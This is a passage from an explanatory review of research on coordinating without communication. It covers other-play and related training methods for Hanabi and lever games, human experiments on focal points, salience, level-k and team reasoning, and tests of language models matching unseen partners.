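Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers in a partner's hand. Good teams use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. A hint about blue might mean "play your newest card", but a hint about red could work equally well. Swapping colours throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged, so other-play relabels the colours.

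The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and network design. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable, which tied their decisions more closely to facts about the cards.

| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
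| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but were nearly useless with strangers. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an unfamiliar partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which uses relabelling, removed most of these codes. Card prediction alone helped even more, so relabelling is not the only way to make agents compatible.

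Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. On matched decks, the other-play bot did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so an agent can coordinate well with near-copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people.

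### Ties that other-play cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the argument for other-play, which assumes that only one strategy gets the best score, not counting relabelled versions of it. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. The agents gain 1 point when they pull the same lever and lose 1 point when they pull different ones, and after the first round each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

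Under other-play, both agents pull a lever at random in the first round, and do so again in the second if they miss. If they match, both can repeat the same lever or both can switch to the other one. Either plan then guarantees a match in the second round, so each earns an average of half a point over the whole game, and other-play gives no basis for choosing between them. But an agent that repeats and an agent that switches will always miss after a successful first round, for an average of minus half a point. If training produces the two kinds equally often, strangers average zero, the same as if they pulled levers at random throughout.

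Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this flaw explains part of the eight-point gap between other-play's two scores in Hanabi. They fixed it by training up to 32 agents, scoring each one with a neural network whose random weights were fixed, and keeping the highest scorer. Every designer had to use the same network. They proved that other-play with such a tie-breaking rule is the best possible solution to the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it, and in their test games it came close to the best possible score.

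Treutlein and colleagues did not consider an agreed scoring formula a satisfactory answer, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula could almost as well agree on a lever, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without such arrangements. A natural preference would be better. Most people would probably repeat a choice that had just worked, and a general preference for simple strategies would lead agents to do the same. The researchers therefore proposed that designers share only high-level ideas about training, and no code, settings or random numbers, though they admitted that they had no precise way to separate an idea from a detail. In effect, agents would choose the repeating strategy because it is salient, and the version without labels had left out salience.

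### Later training methods

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) extended other-play to a wider class of relabellings. The original method uses only relabellings that leave the whole game unchanged, and somebody has to list them. The newer method also accepts relabellings that turn one excellent strategy into another, and the agents discover these through practice. In Hanabi, separately trained self-play agents scored 4.02 together. Other-play with all 120 rearrangements of the colours raised this to 8.61, and eleven learned relabellings raised it to 21.64.

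In Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks must work together, the newer method raised the score between strangers from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the agents' score with their own training partners from 162 to 28. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because relabelling the levers cannot turn repeating a choice into switching.

The difficulty disappears with three levers. If the agents pull different levers in the first round, only one lever remains unpulled, and both can choose it in the second. If they match, that lever is the only one that has been pulled, so they pull it again. With 1 point for a match and 0 for a miss, they average one third of a point in the first round and always score 1 in the second.

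Another approach is to reward randomness heavily during training, which discourages agents from settling on arbitrary preferences. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) report that Forkel and colleagues used this method to get the best Hanabi scores between separately trained agents. Benintendi and colleagues then built a game that the method can't solve. Two agents must choose the same card out of five, and the colours and positions are interchangeable. Self-play agents always matched their training partners but matched strangers only at the chance rate. Other-play agents matched both only at chance, and agents trained with extra randomness matched strangers only at chance, as the symmetry argument predicts.

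Separately trained agents matched 82% of the time once each could see which parts of the picture its partner was attending to during seven steps before the choice. In effect, this gave them a way to communicate and settle on a card, much as two people might by watching each other's eyes, so they were no longer choosing in isolation.

Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used relabelling for nearly the opposite purpose. In their lever game, two agents each choose one of ten equal levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. An agent that has practised with only a few partners may never have seen some of the levers used, so it adapts poorly to a partner who prefers one of them. Relabelling the practice partners' choices exposes the agent to every possible habit, which improves its play with new partners. In Hanabi, the technique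 improved scores with unfamiliar teammates by up to 17%.

Sometimes designers want to stop agents from agreeing too easily. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) describes simulated people who earn rewards for conforming to their neighbours. Ordinary training could lead them all to the same opening guess before any of them received a signal from a neighbour. The researchers used a form of other-play to remove this artificial consensus.

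### Language models and the return of labels

Language models learn about a game by reading a description, so the options always have names. These names give the models something to coordinate on, but they can also create a second focal point. Hayler and colleagues offered models a choice between a lever that paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a lever marked by a big red arrow. Each model wrote a program to play the game. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. If paired, they would fail to match every time, like two agents with different salience functions.

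Alphabetical order was equally unreliable in Cat and Dog. Some programs listed cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they matched cat with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched cat with "off". A German description could reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers agree on a short text about how to coordinate and include it in every agent's instructions. Their first version tells agents to avoid any action that depends on a convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog and collected the certain 5 points. But they also chose the safe option in games where partners could have built a convention as they played, which the researchers consider the lesser failure.

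*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026) tested whether newer models could write programs that work well with unseen partners. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it against itself and revise it, and each run started from differently worded instructions. The programs beat the four earlier training methods in the comparison in all six Overcooked V2 kitchens. In one kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 137 points when paired across separate runs, compared with 46 for the best earlier method. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and the best pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

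These results don't contradict the symmetry argument, because the cooks make many moves and can watch each other. Some of the programs signalled a convention, detected when their partner departed from it, and then tried another. The models were also trained on much of the same text, which may help them coordinate. Chirra and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens.

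The effect of greater ability depended on the goal developers set. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score in self-play, the more capable models had a larger gap between their scores in self-play and with strangers. When they asked for compatibility with strangers, the more capable models were better at that. Greater ability alone therefore doesn't lead to common conventions, since a capable model can also invent a better private code.

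Chirra and colleagues compared several methods for playing Hanabi with different kinds of partner, including a group of bots that had learned from human games and a bot that follows a published set of conventions used by human players. The comparison includes off-belief learning, an earlier method in which agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them.

| Method | With a separate run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows published conventions |
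|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the published conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that had the conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents in the first row are almost perfectly compatible with one another but of little use to the bot that follows human conventions. Fable's program was a far better partner for that bot even without instructions, perhaps because the model's training data included text about Hanabi. Giving it the written conventions raised its score by more than five points, bringing it close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

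## Experiments with people: when salient options work and when they fail

Schelling tried his puzzles informally, so he couldn't tell whether people matched because they were trying to or only because similar people think of similar things. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden separated these explanations. They gave 178 people the same questions, such as "name any flower". They told 88 just to pick an answer, and the other 90 to try to match an unknown partner's answer. Nobody could communicate or see anyone else's answers.

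### Picking and matching

The table shows the most common answer in each group. The match rates are limits worked out from the shares of those answers, except for the coin, where the rate is exact because there are only two answers.

| Question | Top answer when picking | Top answer when matching | Match rate when picking | Match rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | at most 7% | at least 37% |
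| Any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) | at most 34% | at least 44% |
| Any day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) | at most 5% | at least 19% |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | at most 10% | at least 16% |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) | at most 38% | at least 34% |
| Any boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) | at most 8% | at least 25% |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) | 63% | 77% |

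Even the people who were just picking matched each other more often than chance on the coin, because three quarters of them said "heads". But trying to match made a large difference on the open questions, where people have many personal answers to choose from. Many of the pickers who wrote 1971 were probably students giving their birth year, while people who wanted to match a stranger wrote the current year.

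*An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) describes the three kinds of salience that Mehta and colleagues used to explain such results. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when a person has no reason to prefer any answer. It has secondary salience if a person chooses it because they expect it to have primary salience for other people. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would produce a match if both people used it, such as "choose the smallest number".

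The answers about numbers and colours are the most informative. Anyone who knew what the pickers had written and wanted to match one of them would have written 7 and blue, but the people trying to match each other wrote 1 and red. This suggests that many of them were looking for a good rule instead of predicting the first answer a stranger would think of, though they might have been trying to predict that answer and getting it wrong. Asking a third group to guess what the pickers had chosen would have helped to settle this, but Mehta and colleagues did not do so.

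### Gilbert's objection

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert accepted that people often choose the option that stands out, but in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) she denied that an option's salience gives a rational person a reason to choose it.

Suppose two people must choose between the Leeds tags. Both know that #LeedsFlood is the more striking one, both know that the other knows this, and so on. Each still has a reason to write #LeedsFlood only if the other is likely to write it, which is the circle Lewis described. The tag's prominence doesn't break the circle, because being easy to notice is different from being likely to be chosen. Gilbert made the same argument about precedent. If we both used #LeedsFlood last month, I have a reason to use it again only if I expect you to, and you are in the same position.

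The problem arises even when one option is better for everybody. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They each get a large prize if both choose high, a small prize if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. In experiments, more than 96% of players choose high. But the usual assumptions of game theory imply only that each player should choose whatever the other will choose.

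Lewis had partly anticipated the objection, suggesting that people may tend to choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose another, or may expect each other to have this tendency. This breaks the circle, but Gilbert's main point still holds, because the explanation now starts from a habit and not from rationality alone. Of the two well-developed ways to complete the explanation, one builds on the habit and the other changes the question each player is trying to answer.

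### Reasoning in levels

In level-k theory, people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses whatever comes to mind without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, each player expects a mixture of partners from all lower levels. Most people seem to stop early. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, describes a natural instinct to look only one or two levels into problems that allow many more.

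Even a weak habit can produce strong coordination. Suppose that level-0 players write #LeedsFlood 60% of the time and #LeedsFloods 40% of the time. Two of them match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, hardly better than tossing coins. A level-1 player who knows this always writes #LeedsFlood, since that gives a 60% chance of matching a level-0 partner. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to write #LeedsFlood and does the same. Any two players above level 0 therefore match every time.

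This theory answers Gilbert using only ordinary beliefs. Each player acts on a belief about the other, and the chain of beliefs ends with someone who isn't reasoning at all. But the theory's predictions depend heavily on the level-0 habit, which experimenters rarely observe directly. If theorists can choose any habit that fits the results, the theory can explain too many different outcomes. Coordination also requires players to agree about which way the habit leans. If one level-1 player thinks most people say blue and another thinks most say red, both may reason well and still fail to coordinate.

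### Team reasoning

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach proposed a different reply to Gilbert, called team reasoning. Game theory normally has each player ask "what should I do, given what you are likely to do?" In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of choices would be best for the pair, and does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose high.

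The circle disappears because nobody begins by predicting the other person's choice. But the theory has to explain why I should reason this way if I'm not sure that you will. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology. People sometimes come to see themselves as members of a group, particularly when they notice a common interest that they can achieve only together. Someone who doubts that their partner sees things the same way can allow for that when deciding which plan is best for the team. Critics can fairly reply that this only replaces Gilbert's question of why we choose the salient option with the question of why we reason as a team.

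In a pure coordination game, matching on #LeedsFlood is exactly as good for the team as matching on #LeedsFloods, so "do what is best for us" doesn't favour either tag. The team needs a rule for choosing one, and the rules it can use depend on how its members describe their options.

### How players describe the options

Bacharach developed a theory of these descriptions. Suppose my partner and I are each trying to pick the same block from a tray of ten. If I notice nothing to tell the blocks apart, I can only decide to "take a block", and I match my partner one time in ten. If I notice that one block is red and the rest are yellow, I can also decide to "take the red one", which works every time if my partner has noticed the colour too.

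Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, give an everyday version of the idea, which they attribute to Bacharach and Maarten Janssen. Two people have to name the same make of car. Price and country don't help much, because there are several luxury makes and several cheap ones, and Japan and the United States each have several manufacturers. "The most popular make" is a better description because it fits only one.

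The rarest feature isn't always the best one to use, since the other person may have missed it. Suppose two players are trying to pick the same block from a tray of two red blocks and eight yellow ones, and one of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain that only some people notice. Everyone sees the colours, but if both players choose red, they match only half the time because there are two red blocks. Let v be the proportion of people who notice the grain. If everyone who notices it picks the wavy block, a player who does so will match with probability v. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only if v is more than one half.

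The same calculation applies to a clever hashtag. An unusual feature can single out one tag and still be useless for coordination if few other people would think of it.

### The tests in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Level reasoning and team reasoning often lead to the same answer. If most people like roses best and roses are also the most famous flower, someone who predicts what the pickers will write and someone who looks for the best common rule will both write "rose". Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden therefore looked for questions on which the two could lead to different answers.

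Participants received one of three sets of instructions. Pickers chose whichever option they wanted, guessers tried to guess what a picker had chosen, and coordinators tried to match another coordinator's choice. The 1994 experiment had no guessers. Their guesses show what people believe about pickers, even if the belief is wrong.

Suppose the options are Ibiza, Malibu, Bondi Beach and Wolverhampton. Most pickers will choose one of the beaches, and guessers will expect them to. A level-1 coordinator assumes that their partner is a picker, so they face the same problem as a guesser and should give the same answer. Higher-level coordinators expect their partners to choose the favourite beach, so they should choose it too. Team reasoners should choose Wolverhampton, because "choose the one that isn't a beach" leaves only one option, whereas "choose a beach" leaves three. If coordinators often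 choose an option that pickers avoid and guessers don't expect, that is hard to explain by level reasoning.

In the Amsterdam experiment, coordinators chose the odd one out more often than pickers and guessers did, which strongly supported team reasoning. In Nottingham, coordinators' answers stayed much closer to what people picked and expected others to pick, which supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

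The two experiments used different questions as well as different participants, so they can't show that the Dutch think as teams and the English don't. Bardsley and colleagues also had evidence from a questionnaire, and concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. That is plausible, since it takes some thought to see that three things belong together and a fourth doesn't, and some questions may prompt people to look for the odd one out more than others do. But it leaves the theories without a way to predict which kind of reasoning a new question will bring out. Researchers have since used the same questions to test language models.

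### Doubts about the bottom level

Other experimenters have tested level reasoning by keeping the labels the same and changing the game. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. If level-0 players don't think about the game, they should choose the same way there as in a coordination game. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Sugden reported in 2014 that no single pattern of level-0 choices could explain how people played across several such games. Vincent Crawford, a leading proponent of the theory, disputed the assumption that the pattern had to be the same in every game.

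Wolff (2021) found that people's choices varied surprisingly little between games with options labelled, for example, "A", "B", "A" and "A". Their choices closely resembled the ones they made when betting on one of the options in a lottery, where there was nobody to outguess. They favoured options that seemed representative and ones that were easy to reach, such as those that were central or stood out. Wolff found no sign that people were choosing the best reply to this tendency in others, and suggests that they reason strategically until it stops helping, then choose as they would in a lottery.

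If that is right, some apparent focal points are just common habits. Mehta and colleagues' comparison between picking and matching tests this, and on their open questions the difference was far too large for habit alone to explain. Wolff's finding seems more relevant where the options are few and nearly alike, which leaves players little to reason about.

### When one player prefers a different match

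In all these matching games, the players don't care which option they match on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tests what happens when players care slightly.

One of their games used two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. The instructions in their web appendix asked people to imagine being paired at random with a University of Chicago student. When both players would get $100 for choosing the same building, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would match 82% of the time. The researchers then added a dollar to one player's payoff at the Sears Tower and to the other's at the AT&T Building, a small amount compared with the $100 each would lose by failing to match. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to about 60% in both roles, and the expected match rate fell to 52%, barely better than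 chance.

The scenario was imaginary, so people may not have taken it seriously. The researchers also used a plainer game in which players chose X or Y for payoffs of a few dollars. When the payoffs were unequal, matching on X paid player 2 more, and matching on Y paid player 1 more.

| Payoffs for a match | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Expected match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
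| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players matched less often when their payoffs differed by ten cents than when they differed by five dollars. With the ten-cent difference, the match rate fell below the 50% they would have achieved by tossing coins. Selfishness can't explain this, because most people in both roles chose the option that was better for their partner, which led to mismatches. With larger differences, most people chose the option that was better for themselves, which also led to mismatches.

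Crawford and colleagues suggest an explanation based on reasoning in levels. Suppose that once payoffs differ, level-0 players ignore the label and lean slightly towards the option that pays them more, choosing it 53% of the time. A level-1 player can expect the following average payoffs:

| Larger payoff | Choosing the partner's favourite | Choosing one's own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 | 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40 |
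| $6 | 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 | 0.47 × $6 = $2.82 |
| $10 | 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 | 0.47 × $10 = $4.70 |

Level-1 players therefore give way when the difference is ten cents and insist on their own favourite when it is a dollar or more. Level-2 players do the opposite, which is why the choices are never unanimous. This explanation reproduces the reversal in the results, which team reasoning alone seems unable to do. However, it works only if the level-0 lean is between about 50.5% and 54.5%. Outside that range, level-1 players would either insist over ten cents or give way in the one-dollar game too. Nobody observed the lean directly, so the figure is more a fit to the results than a prediction.

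Crawford and colleagues' design shows that a label can work well in a pure coordination game but lose most of its effect when the players' interests differ even trivially. It doesn't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, where people can usually watch each other or try again. The result matters for the flood agents because their payoffs may also be unequal. If one firm's website already uses #LeedsFlood and the other's uses #LeedsFloods, each firm has a small reason to prefer its own tag.

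### Dividing objects on a table

Salient cues can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict, if the problem has a different form. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), pairs of players had to divide a set of valuable discs laid out on a grid. Each player had a home square and secretly claimed some of the discs. Players kept the discs they had claimed unless their claims overlapped, in which case both got nothing.

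A disc's position had no effect on its value, but people tended to claim the discs nearer to their own square and leave the others. Isoni and colleagues found that such cues were powerful focal points and helped players avoid wasting the money, although each player would have liked a larger share.

The difference from the skyscraper game may come from how people see the task. Crawford and colleagues' players chose between two pairs of payoffs, so apart from the label, the options differed mainly in who got more. Isoni and colleagues' players claimed objects, and "the ones near me are mine" is a familiar way to settle who gets what. Such a cue also indicates what each player should take, whereas a building's fame is the same for both players and has nothing to do with who should get the extra dollar.

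Conflict still made coordination harder. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), the same four researchers tested a version in which players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, which might have reduced conflict by leaving them no inequality to argue about. But players failed to ignore their own payoffs, even though knowing them could not help them coordinate, and the cues had only a small effect on how often they succeeded.

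Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, returned to the dispute over how people reason. They noted that most earlier attempts to settle it had asked players to choose between payoff distributions. When players claimed discs instead, they were significantly more likely to claim near ones than far ones, and the overall pattern of claims fitted team reasoning. There was also some evidence that players favoured by the layout did not always accept the advantage. This resembles the excessive politeness in Crawford and colleagues' ten-cent game, and it can spoil a division in the same way, by leaving money that neither player claims.

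### New York fifty years later

Focal points can also fail because the people involved have changed, but some have lasted. Heath and colleagues put eight of Schelling's original questions to American adults aged 19 to 69, recruited from a national database for internet studies. Of the 29 who were only trying to match each other, 86% chose heads and 93% divided $100 equally, close to the answers Schelling had collected half a century earlier.

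Nobody in this group chose Grand Central Station, the answer that made Schelling's puzzle famous, as the meeting place in New York. Times Square came first with 48%, followed by Central Park with 28%. Noon was still the most popular time, also with 48%. Heath and colleagues drew on people from across the country, so the shift away from Grand Central could reflect geography as much as the passing of time. The answers that lasted, such as heads and the equal split, seem to be the ones that depend least on local knowledge.

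Heath and colleagues were mainly interested in groups that want to differ from the majority, such as young people who adopt a style their parents dislike. They told 35 other participants that they belonged to a minority. Each had to match another member of the minority while avoiding the answer of someone in the majority. A further 40 people only had to avoid the majority's answer.

In one question, people chose among 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555. Those in the ordinary matching group mostly chose 100 or 7. Those who only had to avoid the majority most often chose 261 (44%). Members of the minority, who also had to match each other, most often chose 13 (40%). They looked for an answer that was unusual but still recognisable to others with the same aim, rather than just an obscure one.

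Heath and colleagues conclude that people can solve this problem effectively, but the minority matched much less often than the majority. Another question gave the results of a first ballot among five candidates and asked people to coordinate their votes in the second. In the ordinary matching group, 59% voted for Robinson, the leader, and the reported shares imply a match rate of about 43%. The minority had an obvious candidate to avoid, but that did not make an alternative obvious. White, who had come last, was a sensible choice as the opposite of Robinson and received 40% of the minority's votes, but the other votes were so scattered that two members would have matched only about 24% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

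### Partners from different cultures

If people find focal points by drawing on shared experience, they should do worse with partners whose experience differs. Abitbol points out that this follows from all three kinds of salience. People from different cultures may have different things come to mind, guess less accurately what comes to other people's minds, and think of different rules.

Psychologists have some evidence that people even describe the same things differently. In an experiment by Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett that Abitbol recounts, American and Japanese participants watched the same animated underwater scenes and described them afterwards. The Japanese participants said more about the surroundings and about how things were related. On Bacharach's account, this difference could matter a good deal, because people can't use a feature to coordinate unless they notice it. But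 the participants weren't trying to match anyone, and people who habitually notice different things might adjust if they had a reason to.

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, tested coordination across populations with more than 1,000 people online, most of them in India or the United States. Their game had three equilibria. In two, one player received much more than the other. In the third, both received the same amount, but the total was slightly smaller. Participants in India chose the strategies that led to unequal payoffs significantly more often than participants in the United States.

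Neither approach was wrong, since players should go along with the division they expect, whether equal or unequal. But players have trouble coordinating when one expects an equal division and the other expects an unequal one. Participants predicted other people's choices more accurately when those people came from their own population rather than the other one. They also coordinated significantly more often, and earned significantly more, with partners from their own population.

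This is the clearest experimental evidence that coordination depends on who is paired with whom, as well as on each player's ability. A single match rate for the whole group would have hidden this. The evidence about labels is less direct because the options had different payoffs, so the two populations may have disagreed about fairness or risk rather than about which option was obvious. People in different countries also differ in income and experience with online tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their background was responsible. A cleaner test would give both populations the same pure coordination questions, like those Mehta and colleagues used, and compare match rates within and between the populations.

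## Experiments in which language models try to match unseen partners

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the 28 coordination questions that Bardsley and colleagues had given people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times as an isolated choice.

### Agreement on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

A model received a short list, such as five times of the week, and had to choose one item. Its instructions were to pick, guess or coordinate, as Bardsley and colleagues had asked people to do, but its partner was another language model.

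The table gives the average normalised coordination index, on which random choice scores about 1. The Llama column pools three versions of a Meta model, and the Qwen column two versions of an Alibaba model.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam: guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam: coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham: pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
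| **Nottingham: guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham: coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Llama beat the human score in all six rows, and Qwen in all but the last. But the comparison favors the models, because the human index compares answers from many different people, while each model index compares repeated runs of two or three closely related models. One person who answered the same question 90 times would also often give the same answer.

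Agreement was lower when models from different developers were pooled, which is a fairer comparison. Aharon and colleagues report that coordination improved on every task when the models all came from a single family. They also say that people still did better than single families at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions, but in the table people beat only Qwen, and only at coordinating. Their main analysis covers models with public weights, and they also tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on a smaller scale.

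The models' guess scores are harder to interpret than the human ones. In Bardsley and colleagues' experiment, guessers knew that the other person was simply picking. The prompt for the models' guessing task didn't say what the other model was trying to do, so a model could reasonably treat guessing and coordinating as the same task.

### Questions on which people did better

Some large failures don't show in the averages. One Nottingham question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people trying to coordinate chose money, and their index was 4.33 out of a possible 5, meaning two of them matched 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, a match rate of 54%. They had scored 2.80 when they were just picking, so telling them about a partner didn't help. The same change raised people's score from 1.46 to 4.33.

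Another question's options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when guessing or coordinating, while the models mostly split between two answers. An even split gives a match rate of one half and an index of 2.5, which seems good even though the models missed an answer that was obvious to people.

The models had even more trouble choosing among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to its beaches, theme parks and frequent appearances in popular culture. The models almost always took whichever place came first on the list, often explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This would work perfectly if both models were given the list in the same order, but when each list of five is shuffled independently,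 two models that take the first item match only one time in five. As with "take the cup on the left", the rule fails because the same position can hold a different item for each model.

When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing another person's choice mostly said 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. In Bacharach's terms, "prime" is a good description because it fits exactly one option, so two models that both think of it will match. But few people would notice that 1979 is prime, so choosing it would usually fail with a human partner.

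### Cultural hints and longer reasoning

Aharon and colleagues also tried adding advice to the prompts. The most successful addition told the model to decide as someone from Nottingham, or from Amsterdam for the other set of questions. When the model had to guess or coordinate, the prompt also said that its partner was a person from that city. Asked about times of the week, the model now chose Saturday night in nearly every run, and the coordination index reached 4.74.

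| Coordination index | Plain prompt | With the cultural hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama, Amsterdam** | 2.24 | 2.59 |
| **Qwen, Amsterdam** | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| **Llama, Nottingham** | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| **Qwen, Nottingham** | 2.14 | 2.31 |

These figures still measure how often models agreed with each other, even though the prompt described a human partner. Models can agree almost perfectly on an answer that people don't give. Another prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the rest. On the question about Florida, models given this prompt almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. The pick index rose to 4.96, close to the maximum of 5. It was 2.86 in the coordinate version and 2.88 among people, who had mostly agreed on Florida. The prompt to choose the most unusual option also made "win nothing" the prize the models chose most often.

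Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain in coordination from setting OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B to reason longer before answering. With the cultural hint and a high reasoning setting, it often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It also chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour. The researchers call this overthinking. Both choices are connected with Nottingham, but a focal point also has to occur to the partner, and most people would probably notice the year 2000 before thinking of football.

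### Groups that mix people and models

To see how models would do alongside people, Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two sources combined. They compared the index for the combined sample with the index for people alone, and the table shows the change.

| Change in index | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: guess | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: guess | Nottingham: coordinate |
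|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | +0.09 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.19 | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| **"Choose the most different option"** | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.40 | −1.04 |
| **List of focal properties** | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| **Cultural hint** | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.09 | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.49 |

The "list of focal properties" prompt told the model to look for an option that was unique, extreme or central, or the only one lacking some feature. Adding the model's answers to people's answers lowered the agreement index in ten of the twelve Nottingham comparisons and four of the twelve in Amsterdam. The increases are not good evidence that people and the model matched each other. People who are just picking give scattered answers, so adding a group of answers that agree with one another can raise the index even if no person matches the model.

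The combined figure also allows a rough estimate of how often a person would match the model. If half the combined sample came from each source, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two model runs a quarter of the time, and one of each the other half. The combined index is therefore

¼ × (people with people) + ¼ × (model with model) + ½ × (person with model).

On the Nottingham coordinate questions with the plain prompt, people scored 2.18 with each other, and the combined index was 0.87 lower, at 1.31. The model's expected index with itself is at least 1, the score for random choice, so the index for a person paired with the model would be about 1.03 at most. If the model scored 2 with itself, roughly as Llama and Qwen did, the mixed pairs would score about 0.5, half the chance rate. The model apparently tended to choose different options from people, so a person would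 have done about as well, or better, with a partner who answered at random.

### Dividing discs with a person

Models did better with people in the Bargaining Table, a game similar to the one in which Isoni and colleagues had players claim discs on a grid. Here both players must assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player assigned it receives its value. If they disagree, each pays a fine of 20% of its value.

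Aharon and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-oss with human moves that Dor Mizrahi and colleagues had recorded. They also compared it with simple programs from that earlier work, some of which cooperated while others claimed as much as possible. The discs were worth 104 points together. When a disc is disputed, the pair loses the disc's full value and pays two fines, so readers can work out from the pair's total score how much of the value was in dispute.

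| Pair | Combined score | Share of disc value in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 51.5 | 36% |
| GPT-oss and a person | 60.8 to 61.3 | about 30% |
| Cooperative program and a person | 65.6 to 75.7 | 19% to 26% |
| Two greedy programs | −41.6 | 100% |

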